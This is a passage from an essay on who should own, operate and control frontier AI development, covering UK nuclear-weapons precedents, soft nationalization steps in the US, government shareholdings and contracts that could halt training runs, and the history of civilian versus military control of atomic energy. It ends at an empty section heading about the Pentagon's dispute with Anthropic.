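Both contractors and the British government have run the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which designs, builds and maintains the country's nuclear warheads. Wallace (2020), as defence secretary, told Parliament that the contractor Hunting-BRAE began running it in 1993 and that AWE Management Ltd won a 25-year contract in 1999. By 2020 Lockheed Martin owned 51% of that company, and Jacobs and Serco owned the rest. The Ministry of Defence ended the contract early and took over AWE on 1 July 2021.

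Ministers gave fairly general reasons. Wallace credited the contractors with bringing stability but said the ministry had decided to return to direct ownership. The ministry hoped to gain "agility" (DW, *UK to retake direct control of nuclear warheads site*, 2020) and to be better able to invest in technology (Civil Service World, *Government brings nuclear warheads in house to enable investment in technology*, 2020). In its statement on the day of the transfer, the ministry promised a stronger relationship, better management of the warhead program and value for money (Parallel Parliament, 2021).

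The contractors' record gives a clearer explanation. RUSI's *No Go for GOCO*, a commentary from a British defense think tank, lists three major building projects that ran late and over budget. AWE also admitted safety offenses after an electrical incident in 2017 and paid a £1 million fine. The ministry had renegotiated the contract in 2016, supposedly to strengthen its rewards and penalties, but auditors found it poorly suited to long and complex construction work. That failure is a reason for caution about trying to fix a contractor model by improving its incentives.

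But the contractors weren't the only problem. The National Audit Office's *Management of nuclear licensed infrastructure projects* found that three nuclear construction projects had gone £1.35 billion over budget and were 1.7 to 6.3 years late. One was AWE's new facility for assembling warheads. Another was at a site that Rolls-Royce owns and operates (National Audit Office, *Managing infrastructure projects on nuclear regulated sites*, 2020), so the delays weren't limited to government-owned sites. RUSI also blamed the ministry for managing its requirements badly and for losing so much nuclear expertise that it relied heavily on staff on loan from AWE. A change of owner wouldn't have restored that expertise.

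AWE is now closer to a government corporation than to a laboratory inside the ministry. It remains a separate company with its own board, employs the workforce and runs the sites under a contract with the ministry, which owns them. The difference is that the ministry also owns the company. In AWE's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026), fees came to £2.2 million on revenue of £2.15 billion, or about a tenth of one percent. Profit has practically disappeared, and the report gives these results for the year to March 2025:

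| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planned milestones delivered | 100% | 94% |
| Priority orders delivered | At least 85% | 63% |
| Availability of ten critical pieces of equipment | At least 85% | 62% |
| Staff leaving | No more than 8% | 6.4% |
| Staffing shortfall against forecast need | Less than 5% | 11.9% |

Delivery of milestones had improved from 85% the year before. In March 2025 the nuclear regulator also ended more than a decade of extra scrutiny at Aldermaston, AWE's main site. Old facilities and breakdowns explain much of the poor results on equipment and priority orders. Spending on the main program was 8.3% below the original budget, but part of the gap came from pausing some building work rather than from savings.

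Auditors have been much more critical of the ministry's bookkeeping. In the National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence accounts 2024-25*, the auditor couldn't verify £6.13 billion of projects that AWE was managing, because the ministry lacked adequate records. About £1.5 billion of that was for old projects whose recorded value hadn't changed for years. The auditor blamed the problem on weak departmental oversight.

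Officials explained the misclassified spending to members of Parliament in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Some of it dated back to 2007, when contractors ran AWE, but the finance director said that the 2021 transfer had also brought in complicated financial arrangements and old processes that nobody had tested well enough. UK Defence Journal reported that the committee called the missing records "completely unacceptable". In July 2026 the auditor accepted the corrected accounts, in which the Ministry of Defence recorded a £408 million loss.

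None of this proves that public operation works better or worse, because AWE's revenue also rose by 18% in a single year, it is designing a new warhead, and there is no contractor-run AWE to compare it with. AWE's experience does suggest that a state can take over a highly technical organization without causing a mass departure of staff. It also suggests that a ministry can own an organization without knowing what is going on inside it, since the ministry had owned AWE for more than four years when the auditor refused to accept those figures in November 2025.

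### Hiring at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute is better evidence than AWE on whether a state body can compete for AI researchers, because they can choose among several rich companies, while AWE's scientists have few other places to design warheads. The institute tests advanced models for risks to national security and public safety, and employs more than 100 technical staff. Its leaders include people who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

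The government had to depart from its usual practices to achieve this. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the institute approached the commission, which regulates civil service hiring, in 2024 because the people it wanted were in such demand. Together they designed a special recruitment process, which the commission judged successful enough to use with other organizations.

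The institute also had to work around civil service pay scales, which it did by adding a "technical talent allowance" to the normal salary. A job advertisement from about April 2025, reposted by Jobijoba, offered £145,000, more than half of which (£76,230) was the allowance. That is still far below the millions of dollars that AI companies have offered some researchers. The people who accept presumably care about the work or the access to government, and a state-backed project could appeal to the same motives.

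The government's Incubator for AI, which builds tools for public services, hasn't done as well. It had 46 employees in June 2025 against a promised 70, according to Fudzilla, and the responsible department mainly blamed slow recruitment. Its average salary was £67,300. The comparison suggests that special rules make a difference, though the two bodies do different work.

Testing a model is also a much smaller job than building one. A team of a hundred can find dangerous abilities in a model that others have trained. Building one takes engineers who can keep enormous clusters of chips running, prepare the data and repair a training run when it fails. The leading companies employ thousands of people. The institute can offer researchers a chance to examine models from several rival companies, which no single company can. A state project would lose that advantage because it would compete with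 those companies. Some people who join the institute because they worry about AI might also refuse to help build more powerful AI.

Secrecy would make hiring even harder. The institute can employ people of almost any nationality in technical roles, and some roles need no security vetting. But the highest level of British clearance usually requires ten years of residence. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that lengthy clearance can keep experts from sharing their knowledge in classified settings, and that rigid promotion rules frustrate staff. There is little public evidence on how long the institute's researchers stay, so its success at recruiting them shouldn't be taken as evidence that it retains them.

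### Objections and replies

The most serious objection to a takeover is that the staff would leave. The Cairo Review raises this concern about China, where the government has far more power over companies, and warns that a nationalized laboratory could fall behind if it lost its best researchers. The American government couldn't force researchers to stay, because the Constitution forbids involuntary servitude. Paying shareholders for the takeover could make the problem worse, because many AI researchers own shares in their employer and would receive large sums just as they were given a reason to quit.

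Supporters can reply that a takeover needn't change much for the staff. AWE's employees kept working for the same company when its owner changed, and an American government could keep an AI company intact as a public corporation, with its own pay scale and large retention bonuses. If the project also controlled most of the country's advanced chips, researchers who wanted to work on frontier models would have few alternatives at home. That might keep people for a while, but those who objected to the project could retire or move abroad, and resentful employees who stayed would be a security risk.

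Critics also doubt that a government could buy computers and hire people fast enough. Congress funds most agencies year by year, and a late budget can freeze new spending in the middle of a training program. Harris and Harris suggest giving the project money that doesn't expire at the end of the year and letting private investors earn returns from models that the project can sell safely. Money without an expiry date would probably help, but they acknowledge that Congress gives up some of its power over programs it funds this way.

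Another objection to direct government operation is that no outside organization would be involved that could refuse an order. A private company can turn down a contract, and a university running a laboratory can threaten to leave. Public employees can resign individually, but the department can replace them. This matters most if a leader wants to use the project to seize power.

The British state owns the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), but AWE still needs licenses to operate its sites, and a separate regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, oversees its work. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which a board of technical experts would have legal power to approve or reject new training runs. Congress would have to create the board by law, because a president could quickly abolish one set up without Congress. The law would also have to protect members from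 dismissal, or the president could replace anyone who voted to stop a run.

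## The case for leaving ownership and operation with private companies

Private companies already have the staff, computers and model weights that a government would otherwise have to hire, build, buy or seize. Most people who want to leave ownership and operation with these companies still want the state involved. The state could coordinate, regulate, hold shares in or contract with the companies, and each option would give officials a different amount of influence over training and release.

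### Money, staff and competition

The companies can spend far more than any public AI program so far proposed in the United States. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total, roughly $740 billion, is almost 150 times the $5 billion that federal agencies had committed to the Genesis Mission by July. This comparison somewhat overstates the companies' advantage, because the $740 billion also pays for warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and the chips used to answer customers' requests. But even a tenth of it would be about fifteen times the Genesis commitment.

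Private companies raise money from investors who expect a return, so Congress doesn't have to weigh the spending each year against hospitals or pensions. If much of the money is wasted, shareholders will bear most of the loss, unless the government decides the companies are too important to fail.

Researchers can also stay in their current jobs and keep their pay and shares, and most don't need to wait for a security clearance. A company that works for the state under contract therefore avoids the mass resignation that critics of a takeover fear, although some employees might still leave over particular military work.

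Competition helps the government as a customer. If one company turns down a contract, officials can try another, and they can check one developer's claims against its rivals' models. Several firms trying different methods are also less likely to all make the same mistake. But a company that pauses to fix a safety problem may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

### An Apollo-style program

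Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, propose a public, civilian-led program modeled on the Moon landings. Chessen is a former diplomat, and Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They think a secret military project would concentrate power and make the public suspicious of AI. It might also start a militarized race with China, which builds power stations much faster than the United States.

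They expect artificial general intelligence to be useful almost everywhere, so they think the country that spreads it most widely through its economy will win. Their program would fund safety research, technical approaches that companies neglect, shared data and new power plants. It would also help small businesses adopt AI, much as agricultural extension offices help farmers adopt new techniques.

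By one estimate, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4% of US GDP a year, or about $100 billion today. That is twenty times the Genesis commitment but less than half of what Amazon alone planned to spend in 2026.

Chessen and Martell don't say who would decide on training and release. In the Apollo program, companies such as Boeing and Grumman built the hardware, but NASA bought it and decided when to launch. An AI program run the same way would give officials the final say over release, and probably a copy of the model. But the proposal seems closer to a plan to fund research and adoption, which would leave training and release decisions with the companies.

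Members of the existing consortium keep control of their own training. In December 2025, the Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025). A government could ask for more control by making money or computing time conditional on the right to halt a shared training run. The companies would probably accept only if the shared run offered something they couldn't afford by themselves, and there is little they can't afford at current spending levels.

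### Soft nationalization since 2023

In 2024, AI policy researchers began using the term "soft nationalization" for a wide range of government powers over private companies, from reporting duties and inspections to board seats and official approval of large training runs. They expected officials to choose more intrusive powers as security worries grew, and to consider full nationalization only if those powers failed. An article in The Cairo Review predicts a similar escalation. Officials would first find out what companies are doing, then attach conditions to training and release, and later bring the companies into classified work with priority access to chips and electricity.

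The first stage began in 2023, when President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his administration mostly asked for cooperation. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a Commerce Department center test their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

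On 2 June, Trump signed an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at cyber operations to need special treatment. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and officials can't use the order to create a mandatory license for new models.

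An earlier, stronger version of the order had a 90-day review period, according to a legal analysis published by Mondaq. Trump postponed signing a broader order on 21 May, reportedly after calls from the former White House AI czar David Sacks and other industry figures (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the signed order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", as quoted by the law firm King & Spalding. Mondaq's analysis is less dismissive, because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and extra scrutiny, which could make participation close to compulsory in practice.

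Cooperating with the US government didn't protect Anthropic from scrutiny. The company had spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the government and others before the launch. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

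The United States has applied export controls to a particular frontier model, which Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes as the first known use of this kind. These controls normally cover transfers of sensitive technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick extended them to people who merely use a model, which raised doubts about his legal authority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026).

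The Commerce Department's restriction was unexpected because the June order gave the main roles to the NSA and to the Treasury, defense and homeland security secretaries, who only had to consult Commerce. The restriction in effect required a license for a frontier model ten days after the president had declined to create such a requirement. Lutnick withdrew it on 30 June, announcing that "a license is no longer required", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more with the government, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026).

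Officials can halt the use of a privately owned model within hours if the company complies. It is still unclear whether they can do so lawfully, because Anthropic obeyed and then settled. The restriction did not stop Anthropic from training its next model. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a law would at least establish who makes the decision.

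**The White House Accord.** The administration returned to voluntary promises on 29 September, when Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: each company is to monitor its models' abilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the whole process.

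The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan reports that the companies later set an end-of-year deadline for safety teams and auditors, and agreed to publish a timetable for technical controls by the same date. They also promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a board review by then.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive described it as only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord gives officials no power to stop training or release. If an auditor finds a serious problem, the company's own board is responsible for getting it fixed. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission helps lead the White House task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), which also has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI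 playbook*). The next dispute could easily be as confused as the one over Fable 5.

The 2024 researchers were right that the government would extend its influence without buying the companies. They expected a fairly steady escalation, but what followed was much less orderly. One administration created a reporting duty and the next abolished it, and officials imposed an export restriction and lifted it within three weeks. Throughout, the companies decided what to train and, except when officials stepped in, what to release.

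### What a government shareholding would buy

In June 2026 Trump confirmed that officials were considering public stakes in AI companies, so that "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies". *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a plan that White House officials had reportedly been discussing with OpenAI's Sam Altman for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares to an investment fund, which might pay dividends to American households. Altman reportedly had a 5% stake in mind. Sanders had just proposed 50%, and Trump said that some of his and Sanders's economic ideas weren't far apart.

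In September OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. At that valuation, a 5% stake is worth $70 billion and a 50% stake $700 billion. The government would pay nothing for donated shares, but buying half of OpenAI would cost nearly as much as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest in 2026.

The size of the stake matters less than the rights that come with it:

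| Holding | What the government could normally do | Power over training and release |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the votes | Vote at shareholder meetings and receive a share of any dividends | Persuasion only |
| 50% of the votes | Block anything that needs a majority of shareholders, and choose the board if at least one other voter agrees | Indirect, through the directors |
| Special-rights share | Veto the decisions listed in the company's charter or a separate agreement | Direct, if training and release are on the list |

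Owning a percentage of a company's shares doesn't always bring the same percentage of the votes. Meta's and Alphabet's founders, for example, hold shares with extra votes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates this with classes of shares that carry one, ten and 1,000 votes. In a company with 999 one-vote shares and a single 1,000-vote share, the holder of the 1,000-vote share would win every vote. A government could own half of such a company by value and have no control over it.

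Even a majority of shareholder votes would give a government only indirect power to stop a training run. Shareholders elect directors, who appoint a chief executive, who runs the company. If the directors agreed, the government could get a run halted the same day, but if it had to replace the board first, that might take weeks.

The American government already has both kinds of holding, and one share in U.S. Steel gave it more control than about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. It took the Intel stake in August 2025, without a board seat, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. A few months earlier, it had approved Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in return for a golden share, which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or closing some plants. Officials reportedly used it in September 2025 to make the company drop a plan to stop processing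 steel at a plant in Illinois.

A golden share in an AI company could let the state veto training runs above a certain size, model releases and transfers of weights abroad. But the state couldn't use that veto to make the company train a model it wanted or hand over the weights, so the company wouldn't become a state-backed project without a further agreement.

Ownership also gives the government a financial interest in decisions it is supposed to make on safety grounds. Suppose it owned half of OpenAI, and a regulator's decision to hold back a model cut the company's value by 10%. The public would lose $70 billion. With a 5% stake the loss would be $7 billion, which might still worry a president who had promised voters dividends.

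Officials could also favor the companies they partly own. Equal stakes in all the leading companies would reduce favoritism among them, but a startup would face a regulator with a financial interest in its established rivals. Norway owns about two-thirds of the oil company Equinor and leaves offshore safety to a separate regulator. The United States would need a similarly separate regulator that the president couldn't overrule at will.

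### Open global investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence, with shareholders around the world and stronger protection against seizure by any government. Private investors, pension funds and foreign governments would buy shares, perhaps with a cap of 20% for any one country. The host government would still write the rules, and could block a release or stop work on more advanced models until the companies met safety standards. In return, it would promise not to nationalize the companies, tax them punitively or force foreign investors to sell.

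Bostrom thinks that powerful people and foreign governments that had invested in an AI company would defend its property rights and have less reason to race against it. Companies and shares also already exist, whereas a new international organization could take years to set up.

Bostrom argues that leaving AI with private companies, whose shares people around the world can own, would be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If 4.2% of the world's people held equal shares of the project and everyone else held nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for global share ownership is slightly lower, between 0.90 and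 0.92.

The argument about exclusion is stronger than the calculation. The gap between the two figures is small, the figure for shares is a rough estimate, and the comparison treats a citizen's vote and a shareholder's investment as the same kind of influence. Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little say, but argues that they would have even less under an American national project.

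A more serious problem is that the investors' protections could weaken the government's power to stop dangerous work. Bostrom suggests that the company might keep some data centers and weights abroad to make them harder for the government to seize. But the government may then not be able to switch off those data centers in an emergency, and each additional copy of the weights gives thieves another target.

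He also accepts that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI advanced very quickly, so he suggests regular meetings with a government task force, officials placed inside the company, or even a public-private partnership. These would help with oversight but make the promise to leave the company alone less convincing to foreign investors.

Bostrom leaves open whether one leading company or several would be better. Several would compete on price and give customers more choice, while a single company with a long lead could pause for safety work without being overtaken. A state that wanted both benefits would have to get all the leading companies to pause together, which is hard to arrange through ownership.

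### The argument against any government control

Adam Thierer rejects full nationalization and the milder alternatives of equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets. He groups the three together because they all assume that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets.

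Thierer sees markets as a way to discover which technical approaches and business models work. Nobody knows this in advance, so firms have to try them and some have to fail. If the government co-owned AI systems, officials would have to choose which companies to support and which technical solutions to develop, and these political decisions would replace much of that trial and error. Thierer adds that governments have a bad record with communications technology, where central control has threatened free speech as well as innovation. He would deal with AI's harms through broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

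This is a good argument against a 50% stake or a single national champion. It is a weaker argument against a narrow power to stop dangerous training, because competition is a poor way to discover a danger that could hurt people who never bought the product. Thierer's preference for general rules is also compatible with a safety law that applies to every frontier developer.

The Fable 5 dispute supports part of Thierer's case. Officials used an old power in a new way to take a product off the market, without publishing their evidence. They could do this without owning any shares, so keeping the government out of ownership wouldn't be enough to satisfy him.

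### How China directs private companies

China's leading AI developers are mostly private, but the government can influence them in many ways. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and lists model registration, cybersecurity reviews, party channels, public purchasing and the allocation of computing power. State-owned companies also build large computing platforms and bring private firms into national programs. Within these limits, Chinese developers can choose what to train, but they generally have to register a model before offering it to the public.

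A small shareholding can give a state influence over a private company. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops AI models, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. That stake carries more formal influence than the American government's 10% stake in Intel.

According to The Cairo Review, if a company resisted state direction, Beijing would probably try tighter licensing, more party involvement and control over the company's computing power before considering a takeover. But heavy state direction could do China much of the same damage as a takeover.

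The United States couldn't easily copy this approach. American companies can sue the government, lobby Congress and campaign in public, so officials can't rely on informal pressure as much. Unpredictable intervention might also drive foreign customers to open Chinese models that Washington can't restrict.

### Whether a contract could stop a training run

The state's remaining option is to write the powers it wants into a contract. The company would announce every training run above a certain size, pause when a named official told it to, and deliver a copy of the finished weights. Those terms would meet the definition of a state-backed project without a change of ownership.

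A clause requiring a company to stop work would probably be easier to enforce than one requiring it to build something. American courts will sometimes order a company to keep a promise not to do something, but they are reluctant to supervise complicated work that the company doesn't want to do. Even so, a training run could continue for days while lawyers argued over whether the official had good grounds for stopping it.

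The government would therefore want a practical way to stop the run. It could own the computers and lease them to the company, or sign a second agreement with the cloud provider that supplies them. It could also require hardware that works only while it receives regular signed messages. Bostrom suggests such a system to let foreign governments resist an American seizure, but the American government could hold the keys instead. Officials would also need to know enough about the run to decide when to stop it, which is one reason to place outside evaluators in companies.

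The government would have less financial leverage over AI companies than it has over defense companies. Bostrom points out that it can control defense companies partly because it is their main customer. The big AI companies have hundreds of millions of other users, so losing a federal contract might hurt them less than a long pause while their competitors kept going.

Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon when it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. In March 2026, the Defense Department labeled the company a "supply-chain risk", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). By late September, Anthropic was still planning to go public, and its leaked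 prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, Basu reported.

Anthropic complied within hours when the Commerce Department told it to stop an activity, but held out when the Pentagon wanted it to permit one. Two disputes with one company are limited evidence, but they suggest that a government can stop a private developer more easily than it can make one do unwelcome work. That is reassuring for safety, but less reassuring for a government that wants a particular model built.

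If a company refused permanently, the government could turn to a competitor, provided one had a comparable model. Moving a half-finished training run would be much harder, since the new operator would need the data, the code and people who understood both. Legal seizure would be slow and might fail in court.

If the company went bankrupt, American law would let it abandon many contracts that neither side had finished carrying out. The government's right to run an existing model might survive, since customers who license intellectual property can generally keep using it, but the company's promise to train and repair models might not. Creditors would want to sell the weights, perhaps to a buyer the government didn't trust. The government would be safer if it held a working copy from the start, along with the code needed to run it. It could still end up rescuing the company to keep the staff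 together, and taxpayers would then bear losses that private investors were supposed to absorb.

A contract also binds only the companies that sign it. If officials halt one company's training run because the method looks dangerous, a competitor without a contract can keep using the same method. A law covering every frontier developer would avoid this problem. It would also usually still apply in bankruptcy, which doesn't generally suspend a regulator's power to protect public safety. The government would do better to put the power to stop training in a law and use contracts for what it needs from a particular company, such as a copy of the weights and help from the people who trained the model.

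## Civilian or military control of the program

A law that lets officials stop a training run must also specify which officials have that power. In the United States, the main candidates are the Defense Department, an intelligence agency and a civilian body such as the Energy Department. The 2025 forecasters thought civilian control was only slightly more likely than control by the military or an intelligence agency.

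The term "civilian control" can be confusing because the president and the defense secretary are both civilians. Under military control, the defense secretary's department sets the program's goals, spends the money and has first claim on the model. Under civilian control, a separate agency does all this, and the armed forces are a customer, though perhaps the largest one. The president can overrule either, so the choice mostly affects decisions that never reach the White House and the advice the president receives on those that do.

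### The case for military control

Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took over the Manhattan Project in September 1942, and the first atomic bomb exploded in New Mexico 34 months later. People who think the United States is in a similar race over AI want that kind of speed. The Defense Department already has the contracting staff, guards, bases and secure networks that a new agency might spend years acquiring.

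The Defense Department also has long experience keeping expensive programs secret. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites from inside the department, began work in 1961, and the government didn't admit it existed until 1992. The government couldn't hide an AI project that well. The specialists Harris and Harris consulted all agreed that China would notice a large computing cluster from its energy use. Secrecy could still protect the weights and the training methods.

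A military program would also have a clear chain of command. Harris and Harris use the nuclear forces as a model for combining quick decisions with democratic control. Specialists told them that base commanders or similar officers hold some launch authority, under extra checks, so that forces can respond in time. An AI project could likewise let cyber operators make a few narrow decisions on the spot and refer the rest to their superiors. Harris and Harris consider the comparison imperfect because a missile crew chooses little more than where to aim and whether to fire, while a user can ask a general-purpose model for anything.

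One former cyber operator said that superintelligence would be "a weapon for all intents and purposes". If that's right, it would be odd to keep it outside the Defense Department, which owns other major weapons such as the Air Force's bombers.

### The case for civilian control

A general-purpose model has many non-military uses, but a defense department short of chips would reasonably serve its own needs first, delaying work such as drug research. Even Harris and Harris, who worry a great deal about China, want an economic "offramp" to make the project's safer capabilities available to ordinary businesses.

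A civilian agency could probably publish more and hire more foreign researchers than a military one. Publication lets outsiders find mistakes, which matters because developers don't fully understand their own models. But some results would help people break into computer systems, and either agency would keep those secret.

Civilian control also puts some distance between the people who build the model and their main customer. The US Navy lacked that distance with its Mark 14 torpedo in the Second World War. Its Bureau of Ordnance designed the torpedo, supervised production and testing, and judged complaints about it. When submarine crews reported that the torpedoes ran too deep and often failed to explode, the bureau tended to blame the crews, and the Navy didn't fix the last major fault until late 1943. The officers who proved that the torpedoes ran deep, by firing them through a fishing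 net, were also in the Navy. This suggests that military staff can provide the check, provided they don't report to the same boss as the builders.

Harris and Harris fear that a political appointee in charge of superintelligence could end up with more power than any leader in history. This could happen in a civilian agency too, but its head would not also command troops.

Much of the disagreement stems from different expectations of AI. People who expect it to be a decisive weapon within a few years care most about speed and preventing theft, while those who expect a technology more like electricity find military control strange. The United States had much the same argument about atomic energy in 1945, and the record since then shows how well its decision worked.

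### How Groves ran the Manhattan Project

On 23 September 1942 Secretary of War Henry Stimson held a meeting to decide who would supervise Groves. Stimson wanted a committee of seven or nine. Groves objected that so many people would slow the work, and Stimson settled for three. Vannevar Bush, the civilian engineer who organized America's wartime research, became chairman, with the chemist James Conant as his alternate. General Wilhelm Styer represented the Army and Admiral William Purnell the Navy.

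The Military Policy Committee formally set policy for Groves to carry out, but in practice he brought it his plans and it usually approved them. He ran construction, contracts, security and some foreign intelligence, and later helped choose the target cities. The system was fast because he knew nearly everything and very few people had to agree with him.

The Army-run Manhattan Project handled dissent badly. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. The petition went up through Army channels, and Truman never saw it. He might well have ignored it, but the scientists had few other ways to reach him.

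### The fight over the 1946 law

After the war the Army wanted Congress to pass a permanent law quickly. In October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that War Department lawyers had drafted. It would have created a commission of nine part-time members, with a full-time administrator and deputy for the daily work. Serving officers could have held these posts. The commission would have had sweeping power over atomic research, including at universities, and people who broke its security rules could have gone to prison for years.

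May's committee planned a single day of hearings and heard only from supporters, Groves among them. After protests it added a second day.

Many scientists had put up with Army rules during the war and didn't want to make them permanent. They disliked the penalties and the power over university laboratories. They also suspected that part-time commissioners would leave the real power to the administrator, who might be a general, perhaps even Groves. Some thought a military agency would spoil the chances of an international agreement on the bomb. The scientists formed what became the Federation of American Scientists and went to Washington to lobby.

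Scientists were on both sides of the dispute. Bush and Conant testified for the May-Johnson bill, and Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence at first urged Congress to pass it because they thought research would stall without a law.

Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December 1945. It replaced the part-time commission with five full-time civilians, gave the government a monopoly on material for bombs, and provided for much more freedom in basic research. The armed forces would have had almost no formal role. Truman initially supported the Army's approach but later endorsed McMahon's.

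Then in February 1946 the public learned that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had obtained atomic secrets, and many people in Congress doubted that civilians could guard the rest. Klaus Fuchs had spied on Los Alamos while Groves ran it for the Army, but Washington didn't find that out for several more years.

Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed, as a compromise, a military board that could review anything it considered relevant to national security. Scientists' groups organized a large letter-writing campaign in protest, and the senators narrowed the board's role to military applications. The board became the Military Liaison Committee.

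Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, and the new Atomic Energy Commission, run by five civilian commissioners, took over from the Army the following January. The commissioners had to consult the Military Liaison Committee and keep it informed on military matters. The committee could take objections to the secretaries of war and the navy, who could appeal to the president. A military officer headed the commission's division for military applications.

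The scientists won civilian control but had much less success on openness. The act made information about weapons and bomb material secret unless the commission released it, and allowed the death penalty for some disclosures. It also cut off information sharing with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. The commission spent most of its early budget on weapons. So a civilian AI agency wouldn't necessarily be open or peaceful, especially if Congress wrote its law soon after a spy scandal.

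### Who held the bombs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the Atomic Energy Commission custody of finished weapons but let the president order their delivery to the armed forces. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to transfer custody to the military. The military argued that the people who would have to use the bombs in an emergency should already have them and know how to handle them. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, thought civilian custody made it clearer that only the president could decide to use them. Truman sided with Lilienthal, who recorded him as saying that the bomb killed women and children and wasn't an ordinary military weapon.

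That decision lasted less than three years in its full form:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| Summer 1950 | After war breaks out in Korea, Truman lets the military keep bombs without their nuclear cores at bases abroad |
| April 1951 | Truman transfers nine complete bombs to the Air Force |
| September 1952 | Truman approves military custody of weapons stored abroad and some at home |
| 1953 to 1955 | Eisenhower moves many more weapons to the military, while civilian custodians keep formal charge of the largest hydrogen bombs |
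| 1959 | Eisenhower gives the military the hydrogen bombs at its bases too |
| 1967 | Johnson orders the transfer of the remaining finished weapons |

Civilian custody of nuclear weapons ended gradually, not through a single order. The stockpile grew from about 50 weapons in 1948 to more than 18,000 in 1960, and the armed forces built their war plans around it. Early bombs had removable cores, so civilians could hold the cores while the Air Force held everything else. Designs of the late 1950s sealed the core inside, which ruled out that arrangement. As warning times shrank, it also became harder to justify making the military collect weapons from civilians.

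The civilian role in designing and building weapons lasted far longer. The Energy Department still does that work through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The military most wanted the finished weapons and could accept civilians making them.

The commission also had a mixed record as a check on the military, its customer. In October 1949 the scientists at a meeting of its advisory committee all opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, and three of the five commissioners agreed with them. Truman ordered the work to go ahead three months later, but he had at least heard an objection from people who understood the physics, whereas Szilard's objection in 1945 did not reach him.

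This history suggests that a formal civilian role can survive for decades in development but may last only a few years in control of the finished product, once the military depends on it. One case can't establish a general rule, and the Korean War sped up the transfer. But the transfer might well happen faster with AI. The commission had to give up a bomb for the Air Force to have it, so each transfer required a visible decision. A civilian agency can give the military a copy of the weights and keep its own, and both may keep calling the arrangement civilian control long after the military can use the model as it likes.

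### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

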